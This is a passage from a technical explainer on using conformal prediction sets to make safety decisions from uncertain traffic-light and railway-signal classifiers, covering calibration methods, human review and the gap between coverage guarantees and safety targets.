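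With the earlier loss table, the car should proceed only if the probability of red is below about 2 percent, so an accuracy of 74 percent is far too low to justify driving on. Suppose red and green are equally likely, and the car sees another vehicle drive straight across. If drivers do this at 90 percent of green lights and 1 percent of red ones, the probability of red falls to 1.1 percent and the car may proceed. If they do it at 5 percent of red lights instead, the probability is 5.3 percent and the car should not proceed. The decision depends on how often local drivers run red lights, and they may do so more often in the seconds just after a change than on average over the whole day.

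The other driver may also be obeying a different signal, such as a green arrow. If several automated cars infer green from one another's movement, one mistake could send them all across. It is safer to use other vehicles mainly as a reason for caution. The system can add red to a set that contains only green when other traffic is stationary, but it shouldn't remove red from {red, green} just because traffic is moving.

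### Whether a prediction set helps a person

The best evidence that people benefit from prediction sets is a randomised trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). Participants identified objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most probable labels, and some saw conformal sets with roughly the same coverage.

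| Task | Labels to choose from | Coverage of conformal sets | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 10 | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People shown conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people shown three fixed labels, but they weren't consistently faster than people without help. The participants had practised on 20 examples and had no time limit on each answer.

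*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results from a large online experiment. For easy images, people who saw conformal sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than people who saw the model's single best label or a fixed number of labels. Conformal sets, especially small ones, had some advantage for images unlike the model's training data. This is somewhat encouraging for traffic lights, since a car would ask for help mainly with unusual images and its sets can't contain many colours.

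A person may also be too willing to overrule a set. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues) cites a large study in which people did worse when they could choose labels outside the set. They sometimes found the true label when the set had missed it, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. However, restricting a driver to the labels in the set would be dangerous, because a driver who can see a red light must be able to stop even if the set is {green}.

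De Toni and colleagues also show that the label sets that help people most may not be conformal. In their example, three labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The person easily distinguishes the second from the third but confuses both with the first. Showing only the second and third labels gives 60 percent accuracy, while the best conformal set gives 49 percent. But this improvement comes from hiding the most probable label, which would be unacceptable if that label were red.

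When the classifier returns {red, green}, the benefit of asking a person depends on what that person can see. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes. One is an expert who always recognises the true label if it is in the set. The other is a person who picks a label from the set at random, and who would be right at most half the time with {red, green}. Hullman and colleagues add that a set doesn't indicate which of its labels is more credible, so people have to find their own way to choose. A train driver who can see the signal directly may be close to the expert, while a remote operator looking at the same blurred video as the classifier may do little better than guess.

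A set of labels can also be slow to read. *AR-CP* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea) replaces the set with a single more general category, such as "four-wheeler" for {car, truck}. The category is correct whenever the set contains the true label. In the paper's experiment, fifteen people wearing virtual-reality headsets counted road users in three-minute scenes with snow, heavy rain or darkness.

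| Display | Identification score | Mental load | Awareness of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4.25 | 15.91 | 2.10 |
| Full prediction set | 8.62 | 14.20 | 4.40 |
| Common category | 10.26 | 12.42 | 5.37 |

The common category did best on all three measures, although the study was small and the participants were counting objects rather than driving. A car with enough room to stop could likewise replace {red, amber} with "stop". The only category that covers {red, green} is "traffic light", which gives the person no information about the colour.

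#### Two seconds to answer

A car travelling at 50 km/h, 60 metres from the stop line, has about two seconds before it must start braking at 3 m/s² to stop in time. In those two seconds, a remote operator has to receive the video, notice the request, find the right light, decide and send an answer. If the car first slows to 30 km/h at 2 m/s², the operator has 4.9 seconds. If it brakes to a stop, the operator can take much longer. The car should therefore start braking before it asks, and treat a missing answer as "stop".

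A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop, plus 28 metres for every second the driver hesitates. If the signal first becomes readable at 300 metres, the train cannot stop before reaching it, whatever the driver answers. Main lines usually have an earlier signal that warns of a stop ahead. When the classifier returns several labels for the second signal, the system should remind the driver what the first one showed.

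None of these experiments tested people under a two-second limit. We think passing on {red, green} would help a train driver mainly by directing attention to the signal, and "check signal" would do that in fewer words. The list of colours would tell a remote operator little that the video doesn't already show, and reading it would use up part of the two seconds.

### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is a natural fallback because it is legal whatever the colour, and a stationary car can keep checking the light for as long as necessary. These are good reasons to stop when a car is approaching an ordinary junction with enough room to brake and nobody close behind.

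The argument fails when another vehicle is too close behind to stop in time. Slowing down early reduces this danger, but a car that slows and speeds up whenever its classifier's uncertainty changes creates another, because the driver behind can't predict what it will do. The racing car's speed traces contain several dips of this kind, and the rule that produced them didn't account for traffic behind.

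Where a vehicle stops also matters, as it does for the train that stops in smoke. Suppose a traffic light's stop line is 12 metres beyond a railway track. A car can wait there safely, but a 16-metre lorry would leave its trailer on the rails, so it has to wait before the track until it knows that it can continue past the light. If the lorry is already on the rails when the classifier returns {red, green}, it should clear them, even if that means crossing the stop line.

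After a car enters a junction, its classifier may return several possible colours for another light on the far side. If the car stops in the junction, it blocks crossing traffic and may hold up an ambulance. Unless the second light has its own stop line with room to wait, the car should usually leave the junction as soon as its path is clear.

A car that stops in a safe place still can't stay there indefinitely. In the glare that Parr and colleagues recorded, a car relying on its camera would have kept waiting after the light turned green. A remote operator is most useful in this situation, because the car is stationary and the operator can take half a minute to watch the other traffic and look for a second signal.

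## Building sets suited to the decision

A car needs its fallback less often if its prediction sets determine its action more often. The sets so far have come from the classifier's probabilities alone, so whether a label is included doesn't depend on whether it would change what the car does. An engineer can instead build the sets using the actions or the whole loss table.

### Merging labels that call for the same action

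Suppose the classifier in Boucault and colleagues' railway example gives these invented probabilities.

| Response | Labels | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No obstacle | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brake | Human, animal, tree, rock | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Speed up | Smoke | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a cutoff of 0.15, the prediction set is {no obstacle} and the train keeps going. If the probabilities are accurate, something solid is on the track in 48 of every 100 such cases. Each braking label missed the cutoff because the probability of an obstacle was split among several kinds, although the train would brake for any of them.

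The engineer can fix this by scoring responses instead of labels. This means adding up the probabilities of the labels that share a response, replacing each calibration image's true label with its response, and running split conformal prediction as before. If the cutoff is still 0.15, the set becomes {no change, brake}, so braking remains an option. The set is now guaranteed to contain the right response with probability at least 1 − α, even if the classifier can't identify the obstacle.

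Merging labels that call for the same action can also leave only one action in the set more often. At 60 metres and 50 km/h, red and amber both mean stop. Suppose the classifier gives a calibration image of an amber light probabilities of 0.83 for red, 0.15 for amber and 0.02 for green. The image's score is 0.85 if amber is counted alone, but only 0.02 if red and amber are counted together. If many of the highest scores came from such images, merging might lower the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75, so that an action needs a total probability of at least 0.25 to be included. Here is the effect on two invented images.

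| Red | Amber | Green | Labels with at least 0.15 | Actions with at least 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.22 | {red, amber, green} | {stop} |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 | {green} | {stop, drive on} |

Merging removes a conflict for the upper image and, for the lower one, reveals a 28 percent chance that the car should stop, which the label set did not show.

Labels with the same best action may have different losses. In the earlier loss table, proceeding has a loss of 100 on red and 20 on amber. A cautious planner can give the merged group the higher loss for each action. With that table, merging doesn't change the max-min choice for any set. This is because the car stops if the set contains red, amber or both but not green, proceeds if it contains only green, and slows if it contains green and any other label.

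The groups change with speed and distance, however. At 25 metres and 50 km/h, a car that can't stop safely may drive through an amber light, so amber belongs with green. A classifier that reported only "stop" or "drive on" would be wrong about amber at some distances. It is better to keep the three probabilities and have the planner add them up within the groups that apply at the car's current speed and distance. Each grouping then needs its own threshold, calibrated on images from the situations where it applies.

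Detailed labels have other uses. A car that detected amber a second ago can rule out green now, which it couldn't do if it had recorded only "stop". A train driver who has braked for an obstacle needs to know whether it is a rock or a person.

Large groups need care because small errors add up. If a classifier gives each of 20 kinds of obstacle a probability of 0.01 when the track is empty, the total for braking is 0.20, which exceeds a cutoff of 0.15. Calibration still ensures coverage, but the train may brake needlessly.

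### Using the loss table to choose the labels

Merging treats two labels as either equivalent or not, whereas *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* uses the full loss table. Its algorithm, Risk Averse Calibration (RAC), builds sets for a planner that follows the max-min rule. It looks for sets with the lowest average worst-case loss over the labels they contain, while keeping overall coverage at or above 1 − α.

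For each of the three invented frames, RAC compares the coverage it could gain with the loss it would incur. The options below use the earlier loss table.

| Set | Action | Worst loss inside the set | Coverage in frame A | In frame B | In frame C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {red} | Stop | 0 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| {red, amber} | Stop | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| All three | Slow | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

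The set {red, green} isn't in the table because the car would slow down for it, with a worst loss of 4, and adding amber doesn't change that loss. RAC therefore includes amber.

Suppose the target is 80 percent coverage. The three reds provide 67.7 percent. An ordinary probability cutoff would next add green in frame C, because its probability of 0.45 is the highest remaining. Frame C's set then contains conflicting labels, and the average worst-case loss rises to 1.33. RAC instead adds amber in frame B, which brings coverage to 81.7 percent. The car stops in all three frames, and the average worst-case loss is 0.33. Each method returns four labels in total.

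RAC makes this choice by giving coverage a weight β. At β = 5, adding amber in frame B contributes 0.42 × 5 = 2.1 through coverage and lowers the guaranteed utility by 1, so RAC adds it. Widening the set in frame C contributes 0.48 × 5 = 2.4 but lowers the guaranteed utility by 4, so RAC doesn't widen it. Higher coverage targets require a larger β. A 90 percent target requires β to exceed 8.3, and frame C then gets all three labels.

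The classifier only estimates these probabilities, so the algorithm finds the price from calibration data:

1. Use the classifier's probabilities and the loss table to work out the set that each price would give for each image.
2. Suppose that the new image's true label is red. Find the lowest price at which at least a fraction 1 − α of all the images, including the new one, have their label in the set.
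3. Keep red if the new image's set contains it at that price.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for amber and green.

The resulting sets have overall coverage of at least 1 − α even if the probabilities are poor, but better probabilities make the sets more useful.

Lowering α can remove labels from the best set as well as add them. For example, an image might have probabilities of 0.45 for green, 0.40 for red and 0.15 for amber. If the set needs 45 percent coverage, the best choice is {green} and the car proceeds, but at 55 percent it is {red, amber} and the car stops. Such low coverage is unlikely for a single image when α is small, but the example shows why no single cutoff on a fixed score can always produce the best sets.

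The paper compared RAC with conformal sets built with three other scores, using the chest X-rays and film ratings described earlier. All the methods used the max-min rule. RAC gave the best worst-case results at every α tested, and the highest average benefit among the set-based methods. Its sets were large on the X-rays, however. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 3.25 labels out of four at α = 0.05, compared with 2.47 for sets built with an ordinary probability cutoff. Choosing the method with the smaller sets would therefore have meant choosing the less useful one.

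### Counting the losses outside the set

RAC can penalize adding red to a set as much as adding green, even though omitting red may cause a crash and omitting green causes only a needless stop. Consider one image with green at 0.90 and red at 0.10, and another with these probabilities reversed. If each set contains only the more likely label, the car proceeds at the first light and stops at the second, and the worst loss inside each set is 0. Adding the other label to either set makes the car slow and raises the worst loss to 4.

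Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP), the algorithm in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, corrects this by including the out-of-set penalty when it builds the sets. For an image with coverage t, it looks for the action with the lowest value of

t × (lowest loss limit that the action meets with probability t) + (1 − t) × (the action's worst loss under any label).

With the same loss table, the calculation for the two images is:

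| Image | One label in the set | All labels in the set | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green 0.90, red 0.10 | Slow, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 | Slow, 4 | 1.8 |
| Red 0.90, green 0.10 | Stop, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 | Slow, 4 | 3.4 |

Adding red to the set for the image that looks green now loses less value, so ROCP does that first. Even before red is added, slowing is the better action, because proceeding would have a value of 0.1 × 100 = 10. The rest of the algorithm follows RAC. It uses the calibration images to set the trade-off between value and coverage, tries each possible label for the new image, and guarantees the same overall coverage. The planner then chooses its action using the out-of-set penalty instead of the plain max-min rule.

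On the X-rays with the original loss table, ROCP made fewer critical mistakes (choosing the worst possible action for the patient's condition) than RAC, but its average loss was slightly higher. With the losses for severe mistakes multiplied by ten, RAC's average loss rose sharply at larger values of α, while ROCP's stayed stable and its critical mistakes almost disappeared. RAC is designed to limit the loss for most patients, not to minimize the average, so comparing average losses favours ROCP. But a car's designer would probably care about the average too, since it includes the rare crashes.

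#### The toy driving test

The toy test described earlier is the closest experiment to driving in either paper. It uses street images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. Its construction explains why the researchers call it a toy.

Each of the eight labels is a combination of clear or blocked ahead, left and right. The researchers derived them from the boxes that annotators had drawn around people and vehicles. An object counts as close ahead if its box is centred in the middle third of the image, reaches into the bottom 40 percent and is at least 15 percent of the image's height. At the sides, only vehicles count, and their boxes need only reach the bottom half and be at least 10 percent of the height. A pedestrian standing to the left therefore adds no penalty for steering left.

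The probabilities came from YOLO11, a pretrained object detector. For each of the three regions, the software took the detector's highest confidence and used part of the data to convert it into a probability. It then multiplied the three probabilities. This assumes that a car on the left makes a car ahead no more or less likely, which isn't true of real traffic, but calibration still ensures the coverage.

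Across 20 random splits of the data, ROCP equalled or beat every other method on both average loss and worst-case expected loss at every α tested. When something was in the way, ROCP was also less likely than RAC to choose an action that would cause a collision. The paper presents these results in graphs, without a table.

The experiment supports the claim that a set builder should account for losses outside the set when the loss from a collision is ten times the loss from a needless stop. It is much weaker evidence about driving, because the car has no speed, each decision concerns one still image, and a "collision" is an entry in the loss table. The comparison also omits a car that always stops, which would never choose a colliding action and would have an average loss between 2 and 6. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much the sets help beyond making the car cautious.

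### Coverage for each colour

RAC and ROCP both guarantee coverage only as an average over all images. If amber lights make up 5 percent of the total, a classifier can reach 95 percent coverage without ever including amber when amber is showing:

0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%.

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 images, of which 550 show red, 50 amber and 400 green. At α = 0.05, split conformal prediction uses the 951st smallest score as its threshold. Up to 49 images can score above it, and all of them could be amber.

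Sadinle and colleagues proposed a separate cutoff for each colour, which fixes this problem. The engineer groups the calibration images by true colour and applies the usual rank formula within each group.

| Colour | Calibration images | Rank of the threshold | Images that may score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 550 | 524 | 26 |
| Amber | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Green | 400 | 381 | 19 |

For a new image, the classifier compares each colour's score with that colour's own threshold. The usual conformal guarantee then holds within each colour, so if the light is amber, the set includes amber with probability at least 95 percent.

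Calibrating each colour separately needs more data. At α = 0.05, each colour needs at least 19 calibration images, or the classifier has to include that colour in every set. At α = 0.01, the minimum is 99. If amber is 5 percent of lights, an engineer who samples at random needs about 380 images to get 19 ambers and 1,980 to get 99. With only the minimum number of ambers, the highest amber score alone sets the threshold, so one strange image can put amber into almost every set.

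Because the amber guarantee concerns only amber lights, the engineer can deliberately collect extra ones rather than sample at random, as long as they resemble those the car will meet. The guarantee also still holds if the car moves to a city where amber shows for longer, provided the lights look the same.

The other drawback is larger sets. Suppose the separate threshold lowers amber's cutoff from a probability of 0.20 to 0.05, which adds amber to the sets for 20 percent of red lights and 10 percent of green ones. Out of every 100 lights, 11 red ones and 4 green ones have amber added to their sets. With room to stop, the additions to red lights don't affect what the car does. The additions to green lights turn {green} into {amber, green}, so under the earlier loss table the car now slows at those four lights. Merging red and amber at this distance would avoid some of the problem, because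 the car needs a separate guarantee for amber only where amber calls for a different action from red.

The designer can also choose a different α for each colour. Missing red is the most dangerous error, so α might be 0.1 percent for red and 5 percent for green. Setting the red threshold would then require at least 999 red images, and more of the sets produced at green lights would include red.

### Coverage for each action

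Good coverage of every colour doesn't ensure that a particular decision is reliable. If a car approaches 5,500 red, 500 amber and 4,000 green lights, with 99 percent coverage for each colour, the sets may still miss 55 reds and 5 ambers. If all 60 of those sets are {green}, and the car also proceeds at 3,600 of the green lights, then 60 of its 3,660 decisions to proceed, or about 1.6 percent, rest on a wrong set.

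With only an overall guarantee, a larger share of the decisions to proceed may rest on a wrong set, because all the misses may occur when the set is {green}. At 99 percent coverage, that share can reach 2 percent if the car proceeds on half of the approaches, and 10 percent if it proceeds on a tenth. In general, the limit is the allowed miss rate α divided by the fraction of approaches that end in that action.

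Action-conditional coverage requires the set to be right often enough for every action the planner chooses:

P(true label in the set, given that the car takes action a) ≥ 1 − α, for each action a.

Calibrating for actions is harder than calibrating for colours because the action depends on the set, whereas the colour of a calibration image is fixed. If the engineer adds red to some {green} sets to make proceeding safer, the car slows at those lights, which changes the group of images that lead to proceeding. Zheng and Jin dealt with a similar circularity by fixing the choice of action before adjusting the sets. Zhu and colleagues adjust both together.

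Their method, AC-RAC, extends RAC by giving each action its own price for coverage.

1. Start with a price for each action. For each image, work out the set and the action that these prices give.
2. Find the lowest price at which the set for each calibration image would contain its true label, given the action.
3. Adjust the prices and reassign the images until the sets are right for at least a fraction 1 − α of the images under each action. The program does this by minimizing the pinball loss, which at α = 0.05 penalizes a price that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.
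4. As in RAC, try each possible label for the new image and keep those that pass.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the resulting sets have action-conditional coverage if the order of the images carries no information. They also give an upper limit on coverage, to show that the method isn't needlessly cautious. It is 1 − α plus

(number of actions) / ((n + 1) × share of cases that get the action).

This limit is of little use for rare actions. The X-ray test had four actions and roughly 2,100 calibration images, and the method chose quarantine for 2.72 percent of patients. For quarantine, the formula adds nearly 7 percentage points to the 95 percent target, so the limit exceeds 100 percent.

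The test results at α = 0.05 were as follows.

| Measure | AC-RAC | RAC |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 4.87% | 30.94% |
| Antibiotics | 1.11% | 0.68% |
| Quarantine | 2.72% | 0% |
| Further tests | 91.31% | 68.38% |
| Average set size | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| Critical errors | 0.35% | 3.99% |

Critical errors fell by more than 90 percent. Zhu and colleagues point out that the sets grew by only 3.7 percent, and conclude that the improvement didn't come from excessive caution. But the share of patients sent for further tests rose from 68 to 91 percent, and the share left without treatment fell from 31 to 5 percent. Much of the drop in critical errors probably comes from this change.

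The measured coverage also fell short of the 95 percent required by the theorem. For one action examined closely, the sets contained the true label 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 87.1 percent for RAC. The shortfall may arise because the proof assumes that the program finds the exact minimum of the pinball loss, while the program runs an approximate search that stops after at most 300 steps. Rarity doesn't seem to be the cause, since coverage stayed at about 93 percent when the researchers cut the target's share of the calibration data from 5.3 to 0.1 percent.

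In the film test, AC-RAC met its target both for recommending a film and for not recommending it, and its average benefit stayed within 5 percent of RAC's. In the X-ray test, with up to ten actions, AC-RAC's critical error rate was between 0.21 and 0.35 percent, compared with 3.35 to 4.70 percent for RAC.

Unlike RAC, the method may fail to find the best policy even with perfect probabilities. Zhu and colleagues describe a safe default action that does moderately well under every label and a specialized action that is best only for a few easy inputs. Borderline inputs can force the method to widen its sets and choose the default more often than an ideal policy would. For a car, slowing is the default and proceeding is the specialized action, so the car would probably slow unnecessarily at some clear green lights.

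If proceeding is the only dangerous action, an engineer may not need AC-RAC. They can check the same risk more simply by counting how often {green} sets are wrong on held-out data, though this doesn't find better sets if the count is too high.

### Sets that agree across several questions

A car's software often has to answer several questions about the same object. *Conformal Prediction for Semantically-Aware Autonomous Perception in Urban Environments* (Doula, Güdelhöfer and colleagues, 2025) covers three: what kind of road user the object is, where it is and what it is doing. If the software builds a separate set of possible answers for each question, some combinations may make no sense.

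Suppose a classifier returns {pedestrian, car} for what a road user is, {pavement, road} for where it is and {walking, overtaking} for what it is doing. These sets allow eight combinations, including a car walking on the pavement. A planner that prepares for all eight may brake for something that can't happen. The Knowledge-Refined Prediction Sets method makes the labels consistent across the three questions while keeping the coverage guarantee. In principle, ruling out impossible combinations can't remove the true one, provided that the rules for identifying them are right.

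On two sets of annotated driving videos, ROAD and Waymo/ROAD++, the method reduced uncertainty by up to 80 percent and increased consistency by up to 30 percent compared with other conformal methods. Neither figure measures how often the method made it clearer what the car should do. Ruling out an impossible label, such as a walking car, helps the planner only if the planner would have acted differently for that label.

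A consistency rule could link a traffic light's colour to its pictogram or to the light for the crossing road. If the sets allow green in both directions, a rule against two greens removes that combination. But a faulty junction can show two greens, and the rule would then remove the true answer.

### Training the classifier on risk

All of these methods leave the classifier as it is and change what happens to its output. An earlier paper, *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022), changes the classifier itself by training neural networks to avoid the errors that do the most harm once a controller acts on them.

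They first estimate the future cost of making a particular error in a particular situation. Training then minimizes

usual training loss + λ × estimated cost of the error,

where λ sets how much the danger counts. They also generate more training images where an error makes the most difference. To find these situations, they subtract the cost of making no error from the cost of making the worst one. A situation in which a crash is unavoidable gets little weight, because a correct reading wouldn't help.

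The first test of this approach used a simulated pendulum that a controller keeps upright using camera images. With the new training loss, the pendulum stayed within its safe range for an average of 492 out of 500 time steps, compared with 234 with ordinary training. In a separate test with only 50 training images, choosing the images by risk raised the average from 152 steps to the full 500.

In the larger experiment, the team simulated 1,000 encounters between an aircraft that detects others by camera and a second aircraft. In each encounter, the two would come within 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically if neither took action. The new training loss alone made a slight difference. Choosing the images by risk reduced the number of near-collisions by 33 percent, and combining the two methods reduced it by 37 percent. The most heavily weighted situations were those in which the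 aircraft had just enough time to get out of the way.

For a car at 50 km/h, the equivalent would be images of red lights taken a little over 46 metres from the stop line, the last point at which the car can stop comfortably. At 130 metres it has time to look again, and at 10 metres it is too late to stop even if the classifier reads the light correctly. Teams usually collect images at whatever distances the recording car passes through, so this change would be easy.

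Corso and colleagues say that their method provides no safety guarantee. They also counted only missed aircraft as risky, since a false alarm doesn't cause a collision. A car trained the same way might stop at many green lights. An engineer can add a coverage guarantee by applying conformal prediction to the trained network.

However, the network's outputs may no longer be accurate probabilities, because the extra term in the training loss raises the probability it gives to an aircraft being present when missing one would be dangerous. If a traffic-light classifier raised its probability of red for the same reason, a planner that multiplied that probability by the loss of 100 for running a red light would count the danger twice.

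## What a coverage guarantee proves about safety

Suppose a supplier calibrates a car's prediction sets at α = 0.001 and the car always takes an action that is safe for every label in its set. The coverage guarantee describes an average over many possible calibration sets, assumes that new lights resemble the calibration images, and applies only to lights the car has detected. It therefore does not prove that this car will act unsafely at no more than one light in 1,000.

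### An average over calibration sets

The probability in the guarantee is an average over the random choice of both the new image and the calibration images. If many teams each collected 1,000 images at random and calibrated the same classifier at α = 0.1, coverage would average at least 90 percent across the teams. Any one team's coverage could be above or below 90 percent, and it would stay at that level because the team's threshold is fixed. Mossina (2024), in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, calls this averaging the main limitation of conformal prediction.

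If no scores are tied, the true coverage of one team's system follows a beta distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), where k is the rank of the threshold among the n calibration scores, and its standard deviation is

√(mean × (1 − mean) / (n + 2)).

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, k is 901 and the standard deviation of coverage is 0.0095, or about one percentage point. About 95 percent of teams would get a system with coverage between 88.1 and 91.8 percent.

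*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) presents a theorem by Vladimir Vovk that limits the system's miss rate for a single calibration set. The miss rate is at most E with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of getting at most ⌊α(n + 1) − 1⌋ heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability E. The last column below gives E for 95 percent confidence.

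| Calibration images | α | Standard deviation of the miss rate | Miss rate that 1 system in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3.0 points | 15.2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.95 | 11.6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.31 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.3% |

The spread in miss rates across systems matters more when α is small. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.001, one system in 20 misses the true label at more than three times the target rate. A designer can allow for this by calibrating at a stricter level. With 1,000 images, calibrating at about 8.5 percent gives 95 percent confidence that a system misses no more than 10 percent of labels.

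### A million images for one in a million

The coverage guarantee requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration images, or 999,999 for α = 10⁻⁶. With that many images, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the system's true miss rate still has a 37 percent chance of exceeding one in a million.

Labelling errors make such a small α even harder to use. If an annotator marks a clear red light as green, the classifier gives green a tiny probability and the image gets a score close to 1. When that score becomes the threshold, every set includes almost every label, so the guarantee still holds but the sets are useless. If annotators mislabel one image in 100,000, collecting more images doesn't help, because the share of wrong labels stays above α.

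### When new lights differ from the calibration images

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Frames from one video violate this. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 frames, 50 from each of 20 approaches, and the frames within an approach are so alike that they all get the same score. At α = 0.01 the threshold is the 991st score, which belongs to the highest-scoring approach. A new approach scores higher than all 20 with probability 1/21, so the sets miss the true label 4.8 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The engineer has only 20 independent examples, but α = 0.01 requires at least 99.

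Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, rejected raw video sequences for this reason and instead took images from videos of 25 French railway lines, spaced at least three seconds apart. In their larger study of 41 lines, Andéol and colleagues raised the gap to five seconds. Images from the same video still share a camera and often the weather. The researchers split the larger dataset by image, so many test images probably come from the same lines as the calibration images. Their tests are therefore better evidence about those lines than about a new one.

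Conditions also change after calibration. Boucault and colleagues list ageing sensors, a new windscreen tint in front of the camera, and new housings for the signal lamps. A change in weather can greatly affect the miss rate even when the calibration set includes that kind of weather. In an invented example, the prediction sets omit the true label for 0.5 percent of images in dry weather and 10 percent in rain. If 5 percent of the calibration images show rain, the overall miss rate is just under 1 percent. In a region where it rains half the time, it is 5.25 percent.

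If the engineer knows how the mix has changed, weighting the rainy images more heavily during calibration can restore the average coverage, though it makes the sets larger. Weighting doesn't help with a lamp type missing from the calibration set. If one light in 500 has a new lamp and the classifier misreads every one, the miss rate for α = 0.001 can rise to almost 0.3 percent.

The methods that Hullman and colleagues describe, which adjust the threshold during use, don't require anyone to know what has changed. In one common version, the system updates its working value of α after each light:

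new α = old α + γ × (target α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, the share of misses over T lights stays within about 100/T of the target, whatever the weather does. But it takes 100,000 lights to bring that margin down to 0.1 percentage points, which is 5,000 hours at 20 lights an hour. Because the guarantee concerns only the long-run share, it permits a cluster of misses at the start of a snowstorm.

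### From misses per light to failures per hour

A coverage guarantee counts misses per light, but railway safety objectives count failures per hour. A vehicle that passes 20 lights an hour with α = 0.001 may have

20 × 0.001 = 0.02 uncovered decisions an hour,

or one every 50 hours.

EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note from the French rail safety authority, cites the harmonised European objectives for technical systems. A failure that could directly cause a catastrophic accident should have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a critical accident, the next grade down, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The requirements below are what conformal prediction would need to meet these objectives by itself, if every miss counted as a failure.

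| Type of accident | Failures allowed per hour | α at 20 signals an hour | Fewest calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | About 200 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 20 billion |

A hundred trains, each passing 20 signals an hour day and night, would take more than 11 years to pass 200 million signals. With α = 0.001, the coverage guarantee allows each train 0.02 misses an hour, which is 200,000 times the objective for critical accidents.

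The comparison exaggerates the gap, because not every miss is dangerous. A set that wrongly leaves out green may only make the train stop needlessly, and other equipment may stop a train that is about to pass a red signal. Suppose one miss in 100 makes the train treat a stop signal as permission to proceed, and the backup equipment fails to stop one such train in 100. The rate is then

0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour,

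which is still 20 times too high for critical accidents. The backup would have to fail no more than once in 2,000 times to close the gap. Multiplying the figures also assumes that the failures are independent. A driver is a poor backup in fog, since fog hides the signal from both the driver and the camera.

Engineers don't agree on a target for learned systems either. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reviews proposals for systems that detect obstacles on the track. One analysis assigns functions a safety integrity level between 1 and 3 out of 4, the strictest. The safe.trAIn research project considers a 1 percent chance of failure on each demand appropriate. That may be reasonable for obstacles, which are rare. If a train meets a dangerous obstacle every 10,000 hours, a 1 percent failure rate means 10⁻⁶ failures an hour.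 If it meets 20 signals an hour, the same rate would mean 0.2 failures an hour.

European rules allow a less strict objective if the applicant shows that the existing level of safety will be maintained, so a comparison with human drivers could matter. Thomas and Conrad mention a simple assumption of 10⁻³ human errors an hour, one twentieth of the 0.02 uncovered decisions above. They also cite a finding that, even in good visibility, drivers can avoid only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles. That finding supports a lower standard for detecting obstacles, but it is little evidence of how well drivers read signals, which railways design and position for drivers to see.

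### Lights the detector never finds

If the detector doesn't find a light, the classifier returns no prediction set for it. The probability that a light gets a set containing its true colour is therefore

P(detected) × P(set contains the true colour, given that the light is detected).

If a detector finds 95 percent of traffic lights and the label set contains the true state for 99.9 percent of those, the planner receives a set containing the true state for only 94.9 percent of all lights. Lowering α can't raise this figure above 95 percent. A missed light may also be more dangerous than a set with many labels, because a planner that receives no detection may drive on.

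Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) developed templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe. They use the term "undercutting defeater" for something that casts doubt on a claim without proving it false. Missed lights undercut any safety claim based on coverage, because the coverage figure can be correct even when the car drives past lights it never detected.

A study of 25 railway lines by Andéol and colleagues used 1,395 images with 2,382 marked signals. They wanted each predicted box to contain the whole signal, so that a later program examining the box wouldn't miss a lamp. Before calibration, only 10.6 percent of the detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes. They then used 700 calibration images to find how far to extend each side. At α = 0.1, measured coverage rose to 92.1 percent with margins in pixels and 89.4 percent with margins proportional to the box's size.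 The proportional margins added 43 percent to the width and 58 percent to the height, which more than doubled the area.

These figures cover detected signals only. In the larger study (3,414 images and 3,508 marked signals), Andéol and colleagues tested a guarantee that also covers missed signals. It requires that, on average, no more than 10 percent of the signals in an image lie even partly outside the predicted boxes. The figures below show how much the boxes had to grow to meet this guarantee, where 1 means no growth.

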